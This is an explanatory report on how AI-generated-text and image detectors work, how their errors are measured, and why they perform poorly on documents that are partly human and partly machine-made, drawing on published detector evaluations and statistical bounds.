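# Why AI-content detectors fail on work that is part human and part machine-made

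## How AI-content detectors work and how their errors are counted

An AI-content detector is a program that scores a text or an image for signs that a machine made it and turns the score into a verdict, usually "human" or "AI". Universities use detectors on student essays, journals on manuscripts and peer reviews, and online platforms on product reviews and photographs. Testers usually give a detector some items that a person made alone and some that a model produced from a prompt, then count its mistakes.

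A lot of real material is neither wholly human nor wholly machine-made. People have a model polish their own draft, rework a machine draft by hand, or replace part of a photograph with generated pixels. In this report, mixed content is any text or image to which both a person and a model contributed. AI-generated content is what a model produced from a prompt, without a human draft or photograph to start from. Detectors do much worse on mixed content than on wholly human or AI-generated content, and the reason has to do with what they measure.

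### Text detectors that measure predictability

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, processes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When it generates text, it mostly picks tokens with high probability. A detector can therefore run a finished text through a language model of its own and check how probable the tokens on the page were. The simplest score of this kind is the average log-likelihood. With the sign flipped it becomes the log-perplexity:

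log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens. A low value means the text is predictable, which suggests that a machine wrote it. Log rank is a similar measure. To compute it, a detector sorts the candidate tokens at each position by probability, finds the rank of the actual token (1st or 40th, for example), and averages the logarithms of those ranks.

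Raw predictability is a crude measure, because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare each passage with its own alternatives instead. Holding the passage fixed, their method samples other tokens that the model might have put at each position, 10,000 samples by default, and computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the log-probabilities of those samples. The score is then

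d = (log p(passage) − μ) / σ

In their data, machine text scored around 3 and human text around 0. They attribute the gap to training, because a model learns the combined habits of everyone whose writing it was trained on, while a person chooses words to fit a meaning and has no particular tendency to pick the most likely one.

Detectors can also make errors because they don't have the prompt. If ChatGPT is asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, its reply will contain words that almost never appear in the same sentence. A detector that has only the reply gives it a high perplexity and labels it human. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides the log-perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under another,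 closely related model. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the division cancels most of its effect. Binoculars classifies text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901, and the capybara passage scored 0.73 even though its perplexity was well above the human average.

These methods work only as well as the scoring model matches the generator. In *GPTZero*, a paper from the company that sells the detector of that name, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. With the detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught between 0.1% and 33% of the machine texts, depending on genre, and Binoculars between 0% and 42%. These results deserve some suspicion because they come from a competitor, and because the test ran Binoculars on a pair of Llama 2 models instead of the Falcon models that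 Binoculars' designers used. But the same two methods scored 91.2% and 93.5% on text from four small open-weight models in *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026). The most likely explanation is that the methods still work on generators that resemble their scoring models, but no longer work on the newest commercial models.

### Trained text classifiers

The other approach is to collect human and machine texts, label them, and train a neural network to separate the two. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe training Pangram, a commercial detector, this way. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Adding random examples soon stopped helping, probably because the network already classified nearly all of them correctly. So they trained a first version, ran it over the pool, and picked out the human documents it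 wrongly flagged. They then had language models write a close counterpart to each and trained the network again on these pairs. Most of the later training therefore uses human writing that looks like machine writing, the kind that leads to false accusations.

GPTZero is also a supervised detector, although people still describe it as a perplexity meter. Adam and colleagues present a network that sorts text into three classes (human, AI and mixed) and scores each sentence separately. They make a good case for the mixed class, since a score of "50% AI" from a two-way detector could mean either certainty that a model wrote half the text or even odds that it wrote all of it.

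Pangram splits a long text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The study also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. When GPTZero's "mixed" labels were counted as AI, the detectors disagreed on 118 articles. Pangram labelled 108 of those AI and GPTZero labelled them human. Nobody knows which detector was right, because published articles don't come with a verified record of how they were written.

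### Image detectors

Some image detectors look for low-level traces, which are regularities in the pixels too faint for a viewer to notice. A photograph carries noise from the camera's sensor and marks from the camera's internal processing. A generated image lacks these but has marks of its own. For instance, many generators enlarge a small internal grid into a full picture, which can leave a faint repeating pattern that shows up as peaks in the image's frequency spectrum.

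Diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, often leave another trace. To save computation, many of them work on a compressed version of the image and use a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild it. This process slightly alters every pixel. A detector can pass a suspect image through the same autoencoder and measure how much it changes. A picture that has already come out of the autoencoder tends to change less than a camera photograph.

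Other detectors start from a pretrained vision model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The vision model turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called features, that summarise its content and general look. The developer then trains a small classifier on the features of real and generated images, without changing the vision model. Vision models of this type usually shrink the picture first, which removes much of the fine pixel pattern before the classifier runs. Detectors that depend on pixel traces are instead vulnerable to resaving the file as a JPEG, which changes those pixels.

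### Counting the errors

Whatever the method, the detector ends up with a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the verdict is "AI". Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human essays and 1,000 AI-generated ones, with these (invented) results:

| Decision threshold | Human essays flagged | Human essays passed | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
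| 0.3 | 80 | 920 | 970 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 970 | 930 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 990 | 850 | 150 |

The false-positive rate is the fraction of human content that the detector flags, which is 8%, 3% and 1% in the three rows. Recall is the fraction of AI content that it flags, which is 97%, 93% and 85%. The rows show the same detector at different thresholds. A vendor can raise recall by lowering the threshold, but the detector then flags more human content. Emi and Spero therefore compare products by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, which is 85% for this imaginary detector.

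AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It can be misleading. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often has little to do with recall when the permitted false-positive rate is below 1%. In tests by the company GPTZero, Binoculars had similar AUROCs on creative writing (0.824) and essays (0.835), but its recall at 1% false positives was 22% on creative writing and 42% on essays.

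A 1% false-positive rate means that a detector flags 1% of human-written work, not that 1% of its accusations are wrong. At the rates in the strictest row of the table, a detector checking 10,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-generated, would catch 85 of the 100. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong.

### How well detectors do on unmixed text

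In one of the more careful independent comparisons of detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including novel excerpts, news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage on the same topic and at about the same length. They scored all the texts with three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and an open-source detector that OpenAI had built on the RoBERTa network to recognise the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

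They also proposed comparing detectors using what they call a policy cap. An institution decides what false-positive rate it will accept, say 0.5%, sets each detector's threshold to stay within that rate, and measures how much AI text each one misses.

| Detector | False-positive rate, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, 0.5% cap | AI text missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
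| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

The ranges run over the four generating models. RoBERTa's low miss rate in the second column is worthless, because it flagged nearly everything.

GPTZero's 100% looks like a catastrophe and is mostly an artefact. Its false-positive rate stayed at 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that its scores bunch up at the two ends of the scale. There was then no setting that flagged 0.5% of human passages; the only way under the cap was to flag nothing at all. Loosen the cap to 1% and GPTZero is a good detector again. An institution that insists on the stricter cap still can't use it, of course. (On a corpus this size, a 0.5% cap comes to about ten human passages, so the difference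 between the two caps is itself only ten passages.)

Originality.ai ranked passages very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 or higher for every genre and model. But it gave many machine-written novel excerpts low scores, so it missed them at a threshold of 0.5. When Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each genre, its miss rate fell to 5% or less. This test favored the detector because they tuned the thresholds on the same passages they scored.

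Short texts were harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of human texts in any genre and missed few AI texts outside the news category. The news rates seem to rest on nine passages per model, too few to mean much. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the short restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages, so the comparison excludes it.

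The products differed much more on text reworded by "humanizers", tools meant to get machine text past detectors. After StealthGPT had rewritten the AI passages, Pangram missed between 0% and 5% of them depending on genre and model, Originality.ai between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. This ranking may not be stable, since in the GPTZero company's own later test, on text from nine such services and other paraphrasing methods, GPTZero caught 93.5% and Pangram 49.7%. Adam and colleagues had fine-tuned GPTZero on output from such services, apparently including the ones in the test, so neither result settles which product is more robust.

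The human passages came from public collections such as Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg, which vendors could have trained on. The 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, also came from a public benchmark. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and caught every AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) offers a better check because it used private writing. It ran both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out, and the false-positive rates for the verdict "AI" were again low. A 2026 test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found error rates of 1% or less for both products on human text and on machine text generated from plain prompts.

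The best commercial detectors can be very accurate on unmixed text, so general inaccuracy doesn't adequately explain their failures elsewhere. The admissions study offers a clue. When its analysts counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI and lowered the required confidence, the false-positive rate on those wholly human essays rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose a great deal when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI.

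### The forms mixed content takes

In interleaved text, a person wrote some passages and a model wrote others. For example, the model may continue a paragraph that the person began, or the person may paste generated sentences into an essay. In AI-edited text, a person wrote the draft and a model then polished or reworded it. Perrone and Romano describe this as a split between content, which is still the person's, and linguistic surface, which is now the model's. A person can also revise a machine draft by hand.

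People tend to combine several kinds of AI help in a real writing session. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor where they could ask a model to continue the text or revise a selected span, then accept or reject the result. The editor logged every step, so the researchers could trace each token to the person, the model, or both. Most earlier datasets simulate a single operation, such as polishing a finished human text in one pass.

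With images, the typical case is a photograph with one region generated by inpainting, in which the user selects an area and a model fills it with new content. Later compressing the file, resizing it, taking a screenshot or photographing a screen changes pixels across the whole image and may remove the traces that a detector needs, even though it adds no second author.

There are no agreed labels for these forms. For example, GPTZero labels a human essay that a model has polished as "AI" rather than "mixed". Dycke and colleagues show that the same document can count as human text under one research definition and as AI text under another.

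## What the correct label is for a mixed document

Testers count a detector's errors by comparing its verdicts with the correct labels. The correct label is clear for an essay that a student wrote alone, or for one that a model produced from a one-line prompt. For a mixed document, someone has to choose the label, and researchers have chosen differently. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, compared several published definitions of LLM-generated text. One covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", so a human essay counts as machine text even if a model only fixed its commas. Another covers only "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent content generated by LLMs". It is unclear whether this covers the corrected essay, and it excludes bad machine writing.

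Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, writes the problem as a formula. Let Z be the complete history of how a document came about and X the finished text. The labels in a dataset come from some rule

Y = g(Z)

that squeezes the whole history into "human" or "AI". A detector sees X and tries to infer Y. It can do this very accurately and still be useless, if g has little to do with what its user wants to know. Schnell lists several candidates for g: some machine-produced words remain in the text, most of the words came from a model, a model wrote the first draft, the main argument came from a model, or the writer couldn't have produced the work without one. There is no reason for these to agree.

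### From a creation record to a label

Dycke and colleagues made the rule explicit enough to compute. They start from a creation record, a log that labels each token as human, AI or mixed and stores the prompt behind every token that a model touched. A mixed token is, for example, a word that the person typed and the model corrected. The machine share of a passage is the number of AI tokens divided by the number of all tokens, so mixed tokens count only in the denominator. The passage gets the label "AI" if

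machine share ≥ τ

where τ, the labelling threshold, is a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to pick. It belongs to the answer key, whereas the decision threshold belongs to the detector.

Their definitions differ on what counts as a passage and which kinds of machine text are acceptable. An invented essay of 20 sentences, each 20 words long, shows how much they can differ. A student wrote sentences 1–5 and 13–16 without help. The student drafted sentences 6–9 and 17–20, then asked a model to polish them, and the model replaced 15 of the 20 words in each. The model wrote sentences 10–12 from scratch when the student asked for a counterargument. The model therefore wrote 45% of the essay's words, 120 through polishing and 60 through generation.

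| Definition | How it assigns labels | Result for this essay |
|---|---|---|
| Document | One label for the whole text, from its machine share | Human at τ = 0.5, AI at τ = 0.4 |
| Boundary | A fixed number of switches between human and AI passages, placed to fit the record as closely as possible | With three switches, sentences 6–12 and 17–20 are AI; with one switch, everything from sentence 6 on is AI |
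| Sentence | One label per sentence, from its own machine share | 11 of 20 sentences are AI at τ = 0.5, 3 at τ = 0.8 |
| Intent | As for sentences, but AI only if the prompt asked for more than polishing | 3 sentences are AI |
| Content | As for sentences, but AI only if the sentence carries a key idea or argument, or answers the prompt directly | 6 sentences are AI, if 4 polished and 2 generated ones qualify |
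| Membership in human text | Word sequences found in a collection of human writing are human, all others AI | Depends on the collection |

At τ = 0.5, the essay is labeled human although most of its sentences are AI. If the label allows only one switch between human and AI text, the best fit to the record puts four sentences that the student typed unaided on the AI side. Under the intent definition, none of the eight polished sentences is a violation. Under the content definition, four of them are, because that definition depends on what a sentence says, not on where the idea came from. So the student's own thesis is a violation if it is in the model's wording, but a generated transition is not. Under the membership definition, "on the other hand" counts as human text even if a model wrote it, and an unusual pair of words that the student typed counts as AI if nobody in the collection used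 it.

Even the 45% depends on counting the 120 polished words as machine-written. If the log had recorded them as mixed, because the student supplied the ideas and the model supplied the wording, the machine share would be 15%.

### Texts logged while people wrote them

Computing these labels for real documents requires a record of how people wrote them. Dycke and colleagues collected the AITDNA dataset for this purpose from the 99 writers who used their logging editor. In each session of about 90 minutes, a participant wrote one text alone and then three with one of five models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The texts were arguments, creative pieces and explanations, and a smaller group of sessions covered scientific writing. The researchers collected 452 texts and discarded any with more than 60 characters pasted from outside the editor, because the log couldn't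 show where the pasted text came from. This left 362 texts, 95 of them written without a model.

The older datasets, most of them scripted, mix human and machine text quite differently:

| Dataset | How people or scripts made it | Average machine share | Average switches between human and AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | People wrote with a model that continued or revised text | 51% | 23 |
| CoAuthor | People accepted single-sentence continuations | 24% | 20 |
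| SenDetEx | Script put generated sentences into human text | 31% | 14 |
| BD | Script put longer generated passages into human essays | 66% | 3 |
| MixSet | Mostly one-pass rewriting or polishing by a model | 65% | 32 |
| DetectRL (polished part) | One-pass polishing by a model | 64% | 50 |

The high switch counts for MixSet and DetectRL are easy to misread. Neither dataset came with a log, so the researchers inferred which words were new by comparing each text before and after the rewrite. Each human word left in the middle of a rewritten sentence adds two switches, so a count of 50 probably reflects one thorough rewrite rather than a person and a model taking turns.

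These two datasets also have an implicit labelling threshold. They label every polished document "AI", including some in which the comparison found no machine tokens. In effect τ is zero, so labelling a practically unchanged human text as human counts as a miss.

AITDNA is closer to real writing than the scripted datasets are, but it isn't a sample of ordinary writing. Participants had ten minutes per text and had to use the model, which may have raised the share of machine-written text. The editor also had no chat window, where a lot of real AI-assisted writing happens.

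### How the scores change with the definition

Dycke and colleagues ran eight open detectors, GPTZero and Pangram on AITDNA and scored the results under each definition, with τ = 0.5. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the fraction of flagged items that really are AI:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. In the table, FPR is the false-positive rate. The commercial tools have no boundary results because their output doesn't directly match what that task requires.

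| Definition | F1, open detectors | F1, GPTZero | F1, Pangram | FPR, open detectors | FPR, GPTZero | FPR, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 0.74–0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 60–100% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| Boundary | 0.61–0.67 | – | – | 43–100% | – | – |
| Sentence | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 89–100% | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Intent | 0.43–0.57 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 59–100% | 54.3% | 60.1% |
| Content | 0.53–0.63 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 50–100% | 50.0% | 56.1% |
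| Membership | 0.59–0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 83–100% | 37.1% | 41.9% |

Six of the eight open detectors had a document score of 0.743, exactly what a program that always answers "AI" would get. Part of the problem is where they set the decision threshold. Two simple methods, log rank and log-likelihood, had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82 on these documents, so their scores do separate mostly-machine from mostly-human texts to some degree, but that separation was lost when the test's thresholds turned the scores into labels.

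GPTZero and Pangram are far better at the document level, and their false-positive rates are probably less alarming than they look. A detector that always answered "AI" would score 0.743, which implies that about 59% of the documents are labeled "AI" and about 148 are labeled human. Of those 148, 95 contain no machine text, and the other 53 or so are mixed documents with a machine share below 50%. The test counted every verdict other than "human" as "AI", so if Pangram correctly called one of these mixed documents "mixed", that counted as a false positive. Pangram's false-positive rate of 15.5% comes to about 23 documents. Since it rarely flags wholly human writing, most of the 23 probably do contain machine passages.

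GPTZero and Pangram both process the whole document once, and the researchers then map the output onto sentences. A given sentence therefore gets the same verdict under the sentence, intent and content definitions, and only the correct label changes. When the labels treat polishing as acceptable, every polished sentence that a detector correctly recognises as machine-worded counts as a false positive, and GPTZero's false-positive rate triples. Dycke and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools have overfitted to the surface of the text. That may be too harsh, since nobody built them to guess what the writer asked the model to do.

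It is less clear that the commercial tools are worse than the open ones here, even though their F1 scores are lower. ADAL, an open detector, flagged 99.9% of the acceptable sentences and still had an F1 of 0.57 on intent. That is possible only if about 40% of all sentences broke the rule. With that many violations, GPTZero's accuracy at finding machine sentences should have given it an F1 above 0.6, but it scored 0.26. The paper may have scored or averaged the two groups of tools differently. The intent and content labels also came from a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which applied the two policies to each sentence. It agreed well with two human annotators (F1 between 0.89 and 0.93), but on only 70 sentences.

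τ matters within a single definition too. Dycke and colleagues held the log-likelihood detector fixed and moved τ from 0.1 to 0.9 at the document level. On all six datasets, F1 and the false-positive rate both fell as τ rose. Between 0.1 and 0.5, which they consider the plausible range for real policies, F1 moved by 0.07 on AITDNA and by as much as 0.8 on SenDetEx. Few SenDetEx documents are mostly machine text, so a higher τ leaves almost nothing to catch. A published F1 on mixed text is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives τ and the spread of machine shares. At τ = 0.5, for example, always answering "AI" scores 0.82 on MixSet, and the best open detector in the test also scored 0.82.

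AITDNA is small, with 362 texts. To check how much this matters, the researchers drew 20 random subsets of the same size from the larger CoAuthor set, and the results stayed close to those for the full set in nearly every case. This suggests that sampling noise is not a major problem, but the check can't show whether other writers would use a model in the same way.

### Edited abstracts and polished peer reviews

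Outside the laboratory, the correct label depends on an institution's rules. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, roughly half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash make three versions of each: a rewrite from the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article as context, and a new abstract written from the article. Pangram and GPTZero scored all of them at a decision threshold of 0.5.

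In the rewrite of the abstract alone, the claims are still the author's. GPTZero flagged 37.6% of these light rewrites of the 2013–2015 abstracts and passed the other 62.4%. If the correct label is "AI", because a model produced the wording, GPTZero missed every abstract it passed. If the correct label is "human", because the author did the research and made the claims, GPTZero was right to pass those abstracts, and the ones it flagged are accusations against people who may have followed the rules.

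| Light rewrites | Flagged: a catch if the label is "AI", a false accusation if it is "human" | Passed: a miss if the label is "AI", correct if it is "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 35.6% |
| Pangram, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| GPTZero, 2013–2015 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| GPTZero, 2023–2025 | 48.5% | 51.5% |

A better detector can't shrink both columns, because they add up to 100%. Pangram separated the older originals from their light rewrites very well, with an AUROC of 0.98, and flagged none of the originals. It can detect that a model was used, but whether that makes it a good detector depends on whether the institution objects to light rewriting by a model.

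The flag rates probably overstate the risk of being flagged for someone who only wants help with grammar. The prompt was to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, which Karr and colleagues concede is closer to generative rewriting than to proofreading.

The paper's best-known conclusion is that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. It compares the flag rate on light rewrites with a miss rate above 96% on all the machine versions after a commercial "humanizer" reworded them. Those two numbers assume opposite labels for the light rewrites, and Karr and colleagues warn in an appendix against treating them as entries in one error table. But the light rewrites alone allow a comparison that doesn't switch labels. After the humanizer reworked them, each detector flagged less than 4%. Whichever label is correct,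 a student who polishes a draft and then disguises the polishing is less likely to be flagged than one who only polishes.

The recent originals raise a different labelling problem because nobody has a record of how they were written. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unmodified 2023–2025 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Neither detector flagged any original from 2013–2015, which suggests that many of the recent flags correctly identify model use, but the data can't rule out other changes in academic prose as the cause.

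Peer review offers the clearest example of conflicting rules. Some conferences ban reviewers from using language models, while others, including ICLR 2026, allow them only for polishing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on human reviews from 2017 or earlier that models had polished. Under a polishing-only rule, the cautious policy is to punish only reviews labelled "AI". This would still lead to wrongful accusations against 3.1% of reviewers who had their text polished if the conference used Pangram, and 3.4% if it used GPTZero. Under a total ban, a "mixed" label also indicates a violation, so the only error is labelling a polished review "human". Pangram makes that error on 74.7% of polished reviews and GPTZero on 10.5%.

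So the two products look equally good under one rule and very different under the other, even though their verdicts are the same in both cases. GPTZero also labelled 1% of the untouched human reviews "AI", which would matter a great deal under a ban. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had polished their text, even a false-accusation rate of 3% would mean over 2,000 wrongful accusations.

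The two studies define light editing differently. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning and technical content, and excluded any polished review that grew by more than a quarter. Pangram labeled only about 25% of those reviews something other than "human", while it flagged 64–80% of the rewritten abstracts. The studies also used different texts and Pangram versions, but the prompt probably explains much of the gap. When Saha and colleagues removed such safeguards, the models added new content more often and Pangram returned "AI" more often.

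Some institutions have already set a numerical limit on how much of a document can be machine-written. According to Saha and colleagues, the 2026 position-paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, because the detector Pangram had flagged a large fraction of their text windows. The strictest cut-off was 50%. This resembles a labelling threshold of 0.5, but the organisers had no record of the true machine share, so they applied the cut-off to the detector's estimate.

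### The argument over binary labels

If the label depends so much on the rule, one response is to stop asking for a verdict of "human" or "AI". Las Vergnas (2026) states this view most fully in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, using an example of two researchers. One has a model construct an argument and accepts the result unread. The other develops the same argument through a long dialogue with the model, questioning and checking each step. Both then ask the model to write it up, and by chance they get identical wording. The researchers did completely different intellectual work, but their texts are the same, so no detector can tell the cases apart, however finely it divides the text or however many categories it uses.

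The reasoning holds, and it applies to any method that uses only the finished text. Such a method can't measure intellectual work, but it may still find machine wording, which both of the imagined papers contain.

Las Vergnas also tried Pangram on texts with a known history. When he reordered the paragraphs of one machine-written text without changing any sentences, its score fell from 89% AI to 65% or 79%, depending on the order. In another text, Pangram reclassified unchanged sentences when the text around them changed. He says these were a handful of informal trials, and some used material outside the tool's scope according to Pangram's own documentation, such as AI translations. The reordering result is still evidence against reading the percentage as a count of machine-written sentences.

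Several groups have tried to detect AI content without using a binary label. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement (where the model takes over higher-level organisation of the language) and fully AI-generated. These classes would at least distinguish the polished abstract from the one that a model wrote from a topic. But someone must still decide which classes are acceptable, and people can now also disagree about the boundary between low and high involvement.

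One proposed continuous measure of human contribution is how much a writer's input helps a model predict the finished text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested measures of this kind on news articles and scientific abstracts and found that a few meaningless strings received more credit than an article's key ideas. Exact strings help a model predict the wording, but they are not evidence of who came up with the ideas. Detecting ideas that came from a model is a different and more difficult task than detecting its wording.

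Las Vergnas would rather have writers document the process, including dialogues, sources, successive versions and decisions. This creation record, with the reasoning included, would distinguish the two researchers, provided it is honest and complete. Las Vergnas grants that such a record is always partial and doesn't prove that the person was in control. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* likewise concludes that a transcript alone can't measure a person's contribution.

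Some users of detectors don't care about intellectual work, though, and for them the binary question is still the right one. Dycke and colleagues give the example of a platform looking for a network of fake accounts that post generated propaganda. The platform doesn't care how hard the operator thought about the message. No machine use by such a network is acceptable, so τ can be close to zero and a single label per document is enough. A conference that bans language models outright is in a similar position. Las Vergnas accepts that detection still has some uses, but he objects to using it as a general measure of work done with AI.

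In the propaganda case, the assumption that no machine use is acceptable holds for the fake accounts but not for ordinary people who use models to tidy up their posts. With τ near zero, their posts also get the label "AI", so the platform needs other evidence, such as how the accounts behave, to tell the propaganda network from ordinary users.

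## How a small machine-made share weakens the statistical evidence

Even if an institution has decided exactly which documents count as "AI", detectors may still miss those with a small machine-made share, because the human part adds noise but no evidence. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how much this weakens the evidence, and it applies even to detectors that nobody has built yet.

### The best possible detector

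Take a detector that must say whether a text came from a human source H or a machine source M, each equally likely. Whatever its method, it ends up flagging some set of texts, A. Write M(A) for the probability that the machine source produces a text in that set, and H(A) for the probability that the human source does. The detector is right when it flags a machine text or passes a human one, so

accuracy = ½ M(A) + ½ (1 − H(A)) = ½ + ½ (M(A) − H(A))

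The best detector flags the set of texts A for which M(A) − H(A) is largest. That largest difference is the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. TV is 0 if both sources produce each text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + TV/2.

Suppose a detector checks only whether an essay contains the word "delve", which appears in 30% of machine essays and 10% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.2. Flagging every essay that contains the word gives an accuracy of 60%, and no other rule based on that word does better. The same formula holds for images, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) applies it to edited photographs.

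TV also limits recall. Since M(A) − H(A) can't exceed TV, recall can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV.

### Whether detection must fail as models improve

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this limit to argue that detection would keep getting harder. They proved that no detector's AUROC can exceed

½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" assumes that more advanced models imitate human text more closely, which would shrink TV and eventually defeat every detector.

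The theorem is sound, but the assumption is much less secure. Nobody can compute TV for real text, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues instead sorted tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared the label sequences. On this crude measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to web text than smaller ones were. But GPT-2 was trained only to imitate such text, while today's chatbots get further training that pushes them toward a particular style.

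Detector results give a more direct check, because recall minus the false-positive rate is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Sampling error aside, Pangram's low error rates in Jabarian and Imas's comparison imply a TV of at least 0.97 on that collection. So the predicted convergence hadn't happened by 2025, at least for text from plain prompts.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, objected that a small TV doesn't make detection impossible if the detector can see more text. With n independent samples from the same source, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. If the TV for a single sample is δ, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as

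n ∝ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

For δ = 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.95, detection takes about 300 samples, ignoring a constant factor. Detection also improved with more samples in the experiments, where a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it saw two texts from a source instead of one. But if the scores follow a bell curve, doubling the independent evidence should have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

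The two papers don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound holds however much text a detector gets, and more text usually means a larger total variation distance. But more text isn't always available. A platform can collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, while a teacher often has a single essay.

### When a source uses a model only some of the time

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument assumes that all the collected text comes from the machine. Suppose instead that a person writes most of an account's posts and a model writes a fraction ε of them. The probability that a post from this account falls in the set A is

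S(A) = (1 − ε) H(A) + ε M(A)

Subtracting H(A) from both sides gives

S(A) − H(A) = ε (M(A) − H(A))

This is true for every set, so the distance between the mixed account and a purely human one is exactly ε times the original TV. If a detector is 99% accurate on unmixed posts, TV is at least 0.98. If we take it to be 0.98, an account with ε = 10% has a distance of 0.098 from a human one, and no detector can distinguish the two accounts with more than 55% accuracy using one randomly chosen post. Accuracy is this low because nine in ten of the mixed account's posts are human, even though the detector recognises machine posts as well as before.

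More posts help, but the number needed depends on the strength of the evidence in each machine post. If that evidence is weak, δ in Chakraborty and colleagues' formula becomes εδ, where ε is the share of posts that are machine-made, and the number needed grows as 1/ε². At ε = 10%, the 300 samples in the example become 30,000. If a single machine post is close to proof, the detector needs only enough posts to include one. At ε = 10%, 22 posts have a 90% chance of including at least one machine post, and the number needed grows only as 1/ε.

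### Dilution inside one document

A single document usually looks more like the case with weak evidence, because one token reveals very little. Many detectors therefore average a score over all n tokens. Let Δ be the difference between the average scores of machine and human tokens, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single token's score. If a fraction ε of the tokens came from a model, the document's average moves by only εΔ. If the token scores are independent, the random error of that average is σ/√n whatever the value of ε. The strength of the evidence, measured in standard deviations, is

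z = εΔ√n / σ

Halving the machine-made share of a document, ε, halves the z-score. The document must then be four times as long to restore the original z-score, so the length needed for equal confidence grows as 1/ε².

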